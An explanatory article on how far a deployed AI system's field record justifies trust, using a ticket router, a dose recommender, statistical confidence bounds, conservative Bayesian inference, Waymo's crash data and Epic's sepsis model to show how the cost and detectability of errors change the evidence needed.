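# When the observed field performance of an AI system is enough to trust it in low-risk uses

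## Two ways to justify putting an AI system to use

Anyone who uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system needs some reason to expect it to work acceptably. Broadly, an organisation can either watch the system do its real job and count how often it goes wrong, or look for the harms it might cause before any user depends on it. Medicines get both kinds of scrutiny, since drug companies run trials before selling a medicine and doctors report side effects for years afterwards. How much of each kind of evidence an AI system needs depends heavily on how serious its errors would be.

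Consider two hypothetical systems that each handle 1,000 cases a day. One routes customer support messages to the teams that should deal with them. When it picks the wrong team, someone there forwards the message, which costs the company about $5 in staff time. The other recommends drug doses to hospital clinicians, and a single wrong dose can kill a patient. If both have a 1% error rate, the router's errors cost about $50 a day, which a manager might well accept, while the dose recommender puts ten patients a day in danger. A record of working well so far might therefore be enough reason to trust the router, but not the dose recommender.

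Companies already run systems much like the router. *TickIt* (2025) describes one at the cloud platform Volcano Engine, where a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to analyse and write it) reads hundreds of customer tickets a day and decides which to escalate. Its developers reviewed the tickets it had escalated wrongly, a sensible way to learn from errors that do little damage. Such errors still cost money. *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a review of how software teams sort incoming problems, calls it "report tossing" when teams reassign a report again and again. On the router's figures, a ticket that three teams pass on costs $15.

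*High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings*, guidance from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, identifies drugs that can do significant harm when used in error. Mistakes with these drugs may be no more common than with others, but the drugs need special safeguards because a mistake can seriously harm the patient. An error rate alone therefore cannot show how the router and the dose recommender differ in risk.

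### Field record, screening and the cost of an error

A field record is the set of successes and failures that people observe while a system does its real job for real users. A vendor's list of satisfied customers is not a field record because it leaves out the failures. Screening means predicting a system's possible harms before release, testing for them, and being able to block the release if the results are bad.

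*Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, an older evaluation, illustrates what screening can find. Clinicians judged the advice of four language models on seven patient cases and marked recommendations that might threaten life. They found such recommendations in 16.3% of their assessments of GPT-4 and 57.1% of those of Claude-2. These percentages are out of date because newer models have long since replaced the ones tested. The procedure remains useful because clinicians can recognise a dangerous dose in written advice. It would count as screening if a hospital used the result to decide whether to release a model.

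A use is low-risk (some authors say "low-stakes") if any small number of errors would do little harm and people could correct them. It is high-stakes if one or a few errors could cause grave or irreversible harm. These terms classify uses, not systems. The language model inside the router might also have a high-stakes use, such as drafting dose recommendations, and routing would no longer be a low-risk use if the support queue began to receive reports of gas leaks. Legal risk classes, such as the "high-risk" category in the European Union's AI Act, are defined by different criteria.

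Systems with good records have gone on to cause serious harm in high-stakes uses. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, is an example, though it used conventional software rather than AI. According to Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, a cancer centre in Texas treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years before its first serious accident, in March 1986. Until then, the staff could truthfully have said that the machine had worked so far at their centre, but it had already failed elsewhere. Leveson's *Medical Devices* dates the first of six massive overdoses to June 1985. *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a page of course material, puts the number of uses before any overdose in the tens of thousands and criticises the manufacturer for confusing reliability with safety. Statistics can help estimate how likely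 an accident is after 500 good outcomes, but those outcomes don't make an accident less harmful.

### Trust, and what merits it

The hospitals trusted the machine in the sense that they kept using it, but this does not show that it deserved their trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) treats trust as an attitude of the person who relies on a system, and trustworthiness as the system's capacity to keep a stated "contract". The router's contract might be that most tickets reach the right team at the first attempt, and the dose recommender's that no recommendation is lethal. On this account, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The paper proposes testing this by measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If their trust does not change, it was based on something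 else, perhaps an attractive interface.

A field record and screening can both supply what Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust, which is based on a system's behaviour rather than on an understanding of its reasoning. They compare it to trusting a doctor because of a long history of correct diagnoses or a degree from a school with rigorous examinations. Cases from real use represent the job better than a test set does, as long as the job stays the same, but nobody controls which cases turn up. Testers can choose cases that target a particular danger, though good results on those cases do not guarantee good general performance. The router should be judged on ordinary traffic, and real use supplies 1,000 examples of it a day. The dose recommender's dangerous cases may be rare, such as a newborn with failing kidneys, and a hospital has good reason to test them before the first such patient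 arrives.

People's trust in a system changes with experience, whether or not the experience justifies the change. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, notes that users revise their beliefs about a system after conspicuous successes and failures. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers often measure trust by reliance, counting how often users agree with a system and follow it. By that measure, a support team that has stopped checking the router's choices trusts the router, but this doesn't show that the trust is justified.

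*CRiDiT* (2026) expresses the mismatch as a difference, Δ = H − M, where H is an estimate of a person's trust in a system and M is an estimate of the system's trustworthiness at the same moment. The person over-trusts the system if Δ is greater than a chosen threshold τ and under-trusts it if Δ is less than −τ. Trust is well calibrated if Δ is anywhere between. A smaller τ suits a higher-risk use. For example, if H is 0.90 and M is 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap is 0.10. With τ at 0.15, the router's users could carry on as they are, but with τ at 0.05, the clinicians would need a warning. Estimating M requires evidence such as a field record or the results of screening.

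Users also face different kinds of decisions. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) separates tasks that people delegate, where they must trust or distrust the system as a whole, from decision support, where they judge case by case. A company that installs the router delegates the sorting, so the router's average performance on past tickets is close to what the company needs to know. A clinician has to decide whether a recommended dose is right for a particular patient. A good average helps the clinician much less, because it does not show which recommendations are bad.

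All of this concerns the deployed system, which includes more than the model. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic and regulatory definitions and proposed that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture, while a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. For the router, these might include the list of teams, the rules for urgent tickets and the button staff use to return a misrouted ticket. The distinction has had legal consequences. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case in which a court found the developers of an application called AlienChat at fault, rather than the underlying model, because system-level components had elicited obscene material.

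Screening can miss such components if testers examine only the model. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) criticize evaluators for concentrating on outputs, such as benchmark scores and refusal rates, when trust depends on outcomes, the effects of deployment on people over time. This criticism largely does not apply to a field record, which consists of outcomes of the whole system. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue for independent certification, and they want evidence of good outcomes from high-stakes systems too. A hospital that uses a dose recommender should certainly keep a field record, but the record is empty on the first day, when the first patient is already at risk.

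### How practitioners establish trust

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, studied how organisations justify using generative AI, which produces text or code. In March and April 2026 they interviewed 18 senior practitioners in telecommunications, defence, banking, government and other fields about its use in the software they build and run. The interviewees largely agreed that a trustworthy system consistently does what it should and nothing else. They disagreed about how to establish that a system meets this standard, and the researchers sorted their answers into operational, engineering, statistical and containment-based trust.

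Operational trust means trusting a system to the extent that its outputs, in practice and over time, have acceptable consequences for users. This is more or less trust based on a field record. The clearest example came from a development lead at a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines. For decades, airlines have made consequential decisions with optimisation programs whose workings they cannot see. Some 10,000 crew members look at the resulting plan, he said, and wonder why they did not get what they wanted. In his view, generative AI accelerates this existing situation, and the remedy is still to "keep on measuring the outcome".

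He found AI most valuable in real-time recovery, where feedback arrives within seconds, and least valuable in monthly planning, where it takes weeks. He also described what the researchers call the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which a system is right most of the time but can't be trusted because nobody can tell which outputs are wrong. Bosch and colleagues therefore argue that operational trust works well when feedback is fast, but poorly when the signal is weak, late or missing, as it is when failures are silent, or when a single bad output would be catastrophic.

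The router fits within this limit as long as the receiving teams report misroutes. The dose recommender may fall outside it for two reasons. First, its errors may go unnoticed, because a patient who gets worse on a wrong dose can look like one whose illness is getting worse. Second, the harm may be irreversible. Better monitoring might catch the errors, but an alarm even one second after a fatal injection would come too late.

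Engineering trust comes from staged validation, risk analysis and quality gates (checks that a product must pass before work on it continues). An engineering consultant on autonomous underwater vehicles told the researchers that his customers imagined an operator pressing a button and sending the vehicle off on its mission. He broke that vision into about 250 parts, and the engineers had to take each one seriously before combining them. Engineers once extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled test cycle. In a trial, the $5 million vehicle strayed off course after the third obstacle and triggered its kill switch. The consultant blamed the omitted tests rather than autonomy itself.

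A defender of operational trust could correctly reply that the engineers observed an outcome promptly, but they could do so safely only because someone had already taken precautions against this sort of failure. The failure happened in a controlled environment, and a fail-safe ended it. Without these precautions, the extended vehicle's field record might have begun with its loss.

Under statistical trust, a system counts as correct if its outputs stay within an acceptable range. A defence-surveillance architect could accept varied wording as long as the facts were right, and he wanted continuous monitoring for gradual change. Under containment-based trust, an organisation places no confidence in the model and builds protection around it. The head of a government digital platform, for instance, lets no raw personal data reach the language model. Organisations often combine several of the four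 kinds of trust. A support department could judge its router by its outcomes and still hide customers' names from the model.

An amount of checking that is enough for one use can be too little for another. Bosch and colleagues rated the crew-planning company and an organisation working on driver assistance for cars at the same level of assurance, 3 out of 5. They consider this level adequate for crew planning where outcomes are measured reliably, because people can detect failures in production and recover from them. The driver-assistance architect aims for 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one failure in about 11,400 years of continuous operation, and said of his field that "we don't have trustworthiness at all".

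Eighteen interviews can show that experienced people in real organisations reason in these ways and what conditions they attach, but not how common each way is. The researchers chose interviewees for variety, and their sample leans towards large organisations and people willing to discuss their practices. The study also did not test whether the four ways correlate with accident rates, so it does not measure how safe operational trust is when its conditions are met. The account of operational trust relies heavily on the crew planner, with some support from a bank and a government IT department. The story of the underwater vehicle is based on one man's recollection.

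The fourfold division is also not the only one possible. *The epistemologies of trust*, from George Washington University, divides views of trustworthy AI into a technocratic worldview concerned with measurement, a relational one concerned with the social contract, a critical one concerned with power, and a pragmatic one concerned with everyday verification. Bosch and colleagues concede that a different team might have classified the same transcripts differently. Their limit on operational trust is better supported than their classification because it does not depend on the sample. People cannot correct an error they have not noticed, and correcting it later cannot reverse a patient's death.

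## How many correct outcomes are enough

The cancer centre in Texas had treated more than 500 patients with the Therac-25 when it had its first serious accident with the machine. Just before then, a statistician could have used the centre's record to put an upper limit on how often the machine gave an overdose, but not to show that it was safe. The same short calculation applies to any system with an unbroken run of good outcomes.

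If every case has the same error rate p, and an error in one case doesn't change the chance of an error in another, then the probability of n correct outcomes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n cases without an error, we can rule out every value of p that would give such a run less than a 5% chance. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

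For 500 patients, the ceiling on the overdose rate is 3/500, or 0.6%, so the good record in Texas was compatible with an overdose for about one patient in 170.

As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a paper on autonomous vehicles, 95% confidence in a ceiling on the failure rate means that a system with a higher rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing a record this clean. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the ceiling. That probability also depends on which rates were plausible before the observations began.

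Turned round, the formula gives the number of error-free cases that a given ceiling requires.

| Ceiling on the error rate (95% confidence) | Error-free cases needed | Time at 1,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | less than a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 8 years |

A company that can accept one misrouted ticket in 100 could find out within a day whether its system is accurate enough. For a hospital's dose recommender, even the ceiling in the bottom row may be too high a rate of lethal recommendations. At that rate, with 1,000 recommendations a day, it would endanger a patient's life about once every three years. To establish even that ceiling from a field record, the hospital would have to use the recommender on patients for eight years without a single lethal error.

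### Records that contain errors

A real router will make mistakes. Suppose that in its first three days the receiving teams notice 60 misroutes among 3,000 tickets. The observed error rate, which excludes any misroutes nobody noticed, is 2%. Its standard error, √(0.02 × 0.98 / 3,000), is about 0.26 percentage points, so a 95% interval of two standard errors on each side runs from 1.5% to 2.5%. An exact calculation, which allows for the lopsided distribution of small counts, raises the upper end to about 2.6%.

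At $5 a misroute and 1,000 tickets a day, the interval means that misroutes cost roughly $75 to $130 a day. If the manager would accept $130, three days of tickets are enough. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tickets, so halving the interval's width would take four times as many. That would add nine days and be unlikely to change the decision.

The lower the error rate a team wants to claim, the more extra cases each error requires. One error in the record raises the ceiling from 3/n to about 4.7/n, two raise it to 6.3/n, and three to 7.8/n. To claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000, a team therefore needs about 3,000 cases with no errors, or 7,800 with three. For the dose recommender's ceiling of 1 in a million, the first error adds about 1.75 million cases, or nearly five years.

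A team cannot avoid this problem by restarting its count after each error. A system with an error rate of 1 in 500 has only a 0.25% chance of handling any particular 3,000 cases without an error, but a team that keeps restarting will eventually see such a run. The 3/n formula does not apply to a run selected this way. Restarting is legitimate only if the repair has in effect produced a new system, in which case the earlier successes no longer count either.

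### Adding what people knew beforehand

So far the calculation has used only the count. Engineers usually know more than that, and Bayesian statistics lets them include it. They begin with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible error rates before the record starts. They then apply Bayes' theorem, multiplying the probability of each rate by the chance of getting the observed record at that rate, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

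For example, suppose the manager thinks it equally likely that the router gets 1% or 5% of tickets wrong, and the first 100 tickets all reach the right team. A router with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of getting all 100 right, and one with a 5% error rate has a 0.6% chance. The manager should now be about 98% sure that the error rate is 1%. Unlike a classical confidence level, this 98% is the probability that the claim is true, but it is only as reliable as the prior.

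In practice the error rate could be any number from 0 to 1, so the assessor has to spread the prior over that whole range. One convenient choice is to treat every rate as equally likely. This gives almost the same answer as the classical formula (298 error-free cases instead of 299 for a ceiling of 1 in 100), but it implies a 50% chance, before any tickets are checked, that the router gets most of them wrong, which hardly anyone would believe. Zhao and colleagues warn that such choices add assumptions for which the assessor has no evidence. These assumptions do little harm when there are 60 errors in 3,000 tickets, because the data outweigh the prior, but the conclusion can depend heavily on them when there are no errors.

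Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs that evidence can support, then works out the least favourable conclusion consistent with them. Earlier researchers developed the method for records without failures, and Zhao and colleagues extended it to records with a few failures.

The assessor first sets b, the error rate that the system must not exceed, and ε, a stricter goal that the developers were trying to reach. The assessor then states a probability θ that the system meets the stricter goal. The error rate also has a lower limit above zero, because even a car with perfect software can have a tyre burst. Evidence for θ has to come from outside the field record. It might come from simulation, from the later performance of similar systems that engineers had checked in similar ways, or from a simple safety monitor that can stop the vehicle and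 be verified by conventional means.

Infinitely many priors fit these few beliefs, and the method selects the one that leaves the assessor least confident at the end. If the record contains no errors, this worst-case prior puts all the probability on two error rates. It puts θ exactly at ε, because a system that only just meets the goal is the least likely of the good systems to produce a clean record. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, because a system that only just misses the requirement is the hardest bad system to expose. After n error-free cases, the assessor's confidence that the error rate is no higher than b is then at least

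θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

For the dose recommender, the requirement b is 1 lethal error in a million and the goal ε is 1 in 10 million. The number of error-free recommendations needed to reach 95% confidence in the requirement depends heavily on how confident the assessor already is that the system meets the goal. An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs about 830,000, or 2.3 years' worth, instead of the 3 million that the classical formula requires. Starting at 80% raises the number to 1.7 million, and starting at 50% raises it to 3.3 million, slightly more than the classical number. An assessor who is already 95% confident needs no record at all.

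The guaranteed confidence also depends on the gap between ε and b. If the assessor believes only that the system meets the requirement, so that ε is practically equal to b, the two powers in the formula cancel and the guaranteed confidence stays at θ however long the record grows. This happens because a record without failures cannot distinguish a system that just meets the requirement from one that just misses it.

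A single lethal error greatly increases the amount of evidence needed. With a floor of 1 in a billion, the assessor who began at 90% would now need about 7.7 million recommendations, or 21 years. Under the worst-case prior, the assessor's favourable belief now becomes a belief in a nearly perfect system. Such a system would almost never have made the error, so the error is strong evidence against that belief.

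An assessor does not have to believe the worst-case prior, which is a cautious reading of beliefs the assessor has stated only in part. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that this prior rules out most error rates altogether, which no sensible assessor would do. They also stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. The worst-case prior for "the error rate is below 1 in a million" differs from the one for "the next 10,000 recommendations will all be correct", so an assessor cannot work out one and use it for the other.

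Their own results concern the second kind of claim, the chance of getting through a given number of future cases without failure. They note that some future failures may be acceptable or even inevitable in less critical uses, and they give a version of the problem that allows a stated number of them. That version would suit the router better, since its manager wants to know whether misroutes will stay below, say, 30 a day.

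### Errors that come in clusters

All of these calculations assume that cases are independent, but the router's tickets may not be. If a cloud service fails one morning, 200 customers may write about it within an hour in nearly the same words. A router that misreads one of those messages will probably misread most of them, so the 200 tickets provide little more evidence than one ticket would.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons why failures cluster. Inputs may drift into a region that the software handles badly and stay there. A failure may corrupt the program's internal state and make the next one more likely. Conditions may get steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into rough weather. The paper's model therefore has two unknowns, the overall probability of failure and the probability of failure immediately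 after a failure. The cases are independent if the two are equal, and failures tend to arrive together if the second is larger.

Using conservative Bayesian inference on this model, they found that a record with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with some. To see how, suppose the manager wants an error rate of at most 0.1% and considers two possible routers equally likely. The steady router gets 0.1% of tickets wrong, and its errors are independent of each other. The bursty router gets 1% wrong overall, and its errors come in runs that average 1,000 tickets. At 1,000 tickets a day, it fails for about a day at a time, roughly every 100 days.

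The steady router has only a 5% chance of handling 3,000 tickets without an error, while the bursty one has a 96% chance, because its next bad day has probably not arrived yet. After three clean days, the manager's confidence that the router is the steady one should drop from 50% to about 5%. If the record instead contains two errors on different days, and the router handled the next ticket correctly each time, the manager can be practically certain that it is the steady one, because the bursty router almost never gets the next ticket right after an error. These two errors are more reassuring than a clean record because they show that the router's errors are isolated.

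A longer run of successes would lower the manager's confidence in the steady router further, to below 0.01% after 10,000 clean tickets, because the manager never allowed for a router good enough to make so long a run likely. Salako and Zhao warn more generally that an assessor needs a certain amount of confidence before operational testing begins. Without it, the testing is futile, because favourable results will eventually reduce confidence that the system is reliable enough.

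The example is deliberately extreme, and Salako and Zhao also found situations where assuming independence supports a conservative claim. For a low-risk use, rough precautions are probably enough. The manager can count incidents or days as well as tickets, and wait until the record includes a few outages, product launches and holidays before relying on it.

### The limit on very low failure rates

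The 3/n formula implies that some systems have to be so reliable that failure-free operation alone could never give enough confidence in them, because the testing needed is infeasible. Littlewood and Strigini made this argument in 1993, as did Butler and Finelli, and Zhao and colleagues summarise it. The driver-assistance architect whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed was aiming for 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence would take 300 million hours of failure-free operation, or about 34,000 years for one vehicle.

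A fleet of ten thousand vehicles running day and night would need three and a half years to collect such a record, provided that the vehicles were all alike and nobody changed them during that time. Large-scale deployment is therefore the only practical way to collect it, but it also exposes the most people to a system whose failure rate is still unknown.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to road vehicles in 2016. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance.

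Matching human drivers is also a modest aim. Zhao and colleagues mention a possible target of one fatal event in 10 billion miles, which is about a hundred times better than human drivers. By the same formula, demonstrating this would take 30 billion miles without a death. They argue that conservative Bayesian inference makes some claims feasible to verify when the vehicle's design justifies strong expectations before road testing starts, but they accept that some reliability targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

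### Waymo's crash record

In 2016 a record of 275 million driverless miles was hypothetical. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, now has a record nearly that long. Its latest comparison, announced on 24 September 2026, covers 271.3 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to the end of June 2026.

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that federal regulators require. The human benchmark uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Both counts include crashes regardless of fault. The error bars on Waymo's charts are 95% intervals based on the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events. The intervals below use the same method with the crash counts that Waymo's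 published percentages imply, which are about 183, 80 and 3.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | 95% interval | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.03 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

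For all three outcomes, even the top of Waymo's interval is far below the benchmark, so chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. The result for injuries has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on crash types, reports that Kusano and colleagues found an 80% lower rate when the record covered only 7.1 million miles. It also cites a later study of 56.7 million miles that found significant reductions.

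Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes than expected from human drivers at 170.7 million miles in December 2025 and 94% fewer at 220.6 million in March 2026, and the figure is now 95%. All three percentages imply the same three crashes. The apparent improvement came entirely from adding miles, which raised the number of serious crashes expected from human drivers from about 38 to 58. One more serious crash would have lowered the latest figure to 93%. The count may still change, because Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" in this category if it cannot obtain the police report in time.

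Crash counts without mileage can also make a system look less safe than it is. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but the company was also putting more cars on the road. More than 80% of the crashes reported so far in 2026 caused no apparent injury.

The human benchmark is harder to establish than Waymo's own rate. Waymo's injury rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human benchmarks are 6.71 and 2.49. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because the benchmarks differ. The injury benchmark also includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the overall benchmark would be about 2.6 instead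 of 3.77, and the reduction would still be large, at about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries include no such correction.

A sceptic might also object that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its cars change the present situation, and that nobody has reliable figures for how many miles sober drivers cover. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than vehicles overall and 90% fewer than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap.

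Waymo made the comparison itself, although it publishes the data for others to check. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent body, examined about 50 million driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The institute found an injury crash rate 81% lower than that of human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) rightly adds that the institute's findings support Waymo's results but do not verify them for the full 271 million miles.

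Some of the remaining crashes may be beyond Waymo's control. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. This fits Waymo's own breakdown by crash type, in which injury crashes at intersections are 96% below the benchmark but front-to-rear injury crashes are only 48% below.

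The same review describes a crash that Waymo's comparison leaves out. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison covers only crashes on surface streets in which something touches the Waymo. Requiring contact keeps the comparison fair, because police data do not count untouched human-driven cars either, but it excludes crashes that a stationary robotaxi can cause without being touched. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. For example, a crash count would not include a robotaxi that delays an ambulance.

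The record also covers a limited range of conditions. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The five areas get hardly any snow, and the benchmark cannot adjust for the time of day. The figures also pool many versions of the software. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and elsewhere to improve how it operates around construction sites. *Data* (2026), an Arizona news report, found that the federal data listed no Waymo crashes in Phoenix connected with freeway construction, so the pause was not a response to a bad crash record there.

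Within those conditions, the record is now long enough to support firm conclusions about injuries, airbag deployments and, because the difference is so large, serious injuries and deaths combined. It is too short to support them about deaths alone, and Waymo says this is why it does not report deaths separately. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths, but at least two people died in crashes involving a Waymo before the end of June 2026. One died in a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco, and the other was a motorcyclist in Arizona who had run into the back of a Waymo. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either crash.

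With two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, the 95% ceiling on Waymo's fatal crash rate is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Both crashes are counted, although Waymo was not to blame, because the human rate also includes deaths in crashes where the driver was not to blame. Without them, the ceiling would be 1.1. The comparison is rough because the human rate counts deaths and Waymo's counts crashes. By the same arithmetic, Waymo would need a total of about 580 million miles with no further fatal crash to show that it matches human drivers, or about 710 million with one more. In August 2026, after the period that the record covers, a pedestrian died in Dallas in another crash involving a Waymo, which again was apparently not at fault.

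## Whether errors are noticed

The 60 misroutes counted in the router's first 3,000 tickets are the ones the receiving teams sent back. A billing clerk who gets a ticket about a login problem might instead answer it badly or leave it unanswered, and the ticket would then count as a success. Errors that nobody notices when they happen are called silent failures. The 3/n ceiling on the error rate assumes there are none.

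To correct for unnoticed errors, let d be the share of errors that somebody notices, and assume that people are equally likely to notice any error. If p is the true error rate, a case is recorded as an error with probability pd. If n cases pass without a noticed error, the ceiling of 3/n applies to pd, so the ceiling on p is 3/(nd). For the dose recommender, a ceiling of 1 lethal error in a million required 3 million recommendations. If clinicians recognised only one lethal error in ten, the same ceiling would require 30 million recommendations, which would take about 82 years to collect.

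A record that contains errors needs the same correction. If the teams notice half of the misroutes, the router's true error rate is 4% rather than the recorded 2%, or 40 misroutes a day instead of 20. The manager can't just double the estimated cost, because the $5 estimate is for forwarding a ticket, and nobody forwards a misroute that goes unnoticed. The company may lose a customer over it instead.

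Collecting more tickets only measures pd more precisely. A noticed error rate of 2% could come from a router that gets 2% of tickets wrong and has every error noticed, or from one that gets 20% wrong and has only one error in ten noticed. To tell these apart, someone has to look for errors among the tickets that nobody complained about.

### Checking a random sample

The manager could take a random sample of the 2,940 tickets that nobody sent back and ask experienced staff to check them. Suppose they find 6 misroutes among 300 tickets, or 2%. At that rate, the 2,940 tickets would contain about 59 unnoticed misroutes. Adding the 60 known ones gives 119, so the teams would have noticed about half. Because six is a small count, the 95% interval is wide, from about 22 to 126 unnoticed misroutes. The teams could therefore have noticed anywhere from 32% to 73% of all misroutes, and the true error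 rate could be anywhere from 2.7% to 6.2%. The manager needs a larger sample only if an error rate of 6.2% would be unacceptable.

The checkers should decide where each ticket belongs before they see where the router sent it, because a suggestion can strongly sway an expert. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers chose the right category about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, and about 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were about 80% and 20%. Checkers who can see the router's choice may overlook the same errors as the receiving teams, and the manager would then overestimate d.

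Another method is to misroute 40 tickets on purpose and count how many come back. This takes little effort and does little harm if someone sends the rest to the right place the same day, but a hospital can't do the same with real patients' doses.

Random sampling works for the router because misroutes are common. If lethal recommendations occur once in a million cases, a random check of 300 will almost certainly find none, and finding several would require checking millions. The hospital would do better to review every unexpected death among patients whose doses the system recommended, though this would still miss deaths that looked natural.

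### Errors recorded without detail

People may notice an error and still record too little about it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either lets a self-driving car carry on or intervenes, for example by braking. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by not intervening when it should (a false negative). A detailed log counts the two kinds of failure separately, while a coarse one gives only the total number of failures.

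They applied conservative Bayesian inference to both kinds of log. In their example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions, and needs 95% confidence in a looser limit. As long as the monitor has not failed, it makes no difference whether the log records the type of failure. But if the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who knows the type of failure needs some 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, about a thousand times as many as an assessor who knows only that something failed.

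The assessor with the poorer log is therefore too easily reassured, because the stated beliefs allow for a good monitor that almost never fails in one particular way. Under the least favourable reading, a failure of that type is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never makes that type of error, no number of later successes restores the lost confidence. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible breakdown of the failures by type and using the lowest.

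The analysis assumes that every failure is logged and correctly labeled, so unnoticed failures would be an additional problem. The quantities are also far beyond what a support department needs. The router's manager can still learn from the result, because "misrouted" could mean a password question that arrives an hour late or a gas leak report that sits in the billing queue all weekend, and recording which it was takes a few seconds.

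### Late and missing outcomes

Often nobody can tell at the time whether a system was right. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the lack of reliable correct answers to check against as a barrier to monitoring. It cites research which found that such answers are often late, expensive or unavailable once a system is in use.

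The best-known medical example is a model that the health-records company Epic supplied to hundreds of American hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the model misses a patient, there is no alert to dispute, and a doctor who recognises the illness unaided has no reason to report a software error. To find the misses, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan had to go back through 38,455 hospital stays and establish which patients had developed sepsis. They reported in 2021 that the model had missed 67% of those patients, although it had raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

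In the study, Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so random guessing would score 0.5. The difference went unnoticed through years of use in many hospitals because hardly anyone had compared the scores with what later happened to the patients.

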